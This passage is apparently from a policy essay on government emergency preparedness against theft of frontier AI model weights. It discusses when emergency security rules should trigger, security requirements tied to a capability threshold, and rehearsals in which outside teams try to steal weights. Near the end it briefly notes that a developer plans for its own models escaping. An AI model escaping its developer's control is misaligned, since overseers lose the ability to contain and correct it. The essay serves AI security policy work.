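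Researchers have proposed similar preparation for AI. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of emergency, including a foreign actor's theft of a powerful model's weights. They recommended planning for such events as governments do for pandemics and terrorism. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky suggested that developers and governments agree in advance on what they will do if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. Several developers have adopted similar policies but can rewrite them.

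The event that triggers emergency rules matters as much as their text. The public would readily accept a confirmed theft as the trigger, but a spy who copied the weights quietly might never set it off, and a company that suspected a theft would have another reason not to look too closely. Officials could also count credible evidence of an intruder on the network that holds the weights. They would then need to protect companies that reported early, or those companies would be penalized for their honesty.

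A second option is to impose security rules once a model is dangerous enough to be worth stealing, whether or not anyone has tried to steal it. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA already tests models' hacking skills against a classified threshold, although developers take part voluntarily. Congress could attach security requirements to that test, so that developers had to protect a model properly before they finished training it. But officials would have to impose costs on companies before any theft had occurred, and the record of the past few years suggests they rarely want to.

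A prepared order could use both triggers. The quick measures could wait for a theft or a serious intrusion, since developers can adopt them within weeks, but the slower ones would have to begin when models approached the threshold. Work on chips and secure buildings can't wait for either event, so Thiergart and colleagues put those requirements first in their draft. They would leave it to the developer to decide on the later switch to SL5, but a government that had helped pay for the preparation could reasonably ask for a say in that decision.

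Officials would also have to keep the order up to date. An order written in 2024 might have assumed that only people try to steal weights, whereas Anthropic now plans for the possibility that its own models escape. Once a year, the agencies and developers could rehearse the order by having an outside team try to steal a dummy weight file, then rewrite whatever had not worked.
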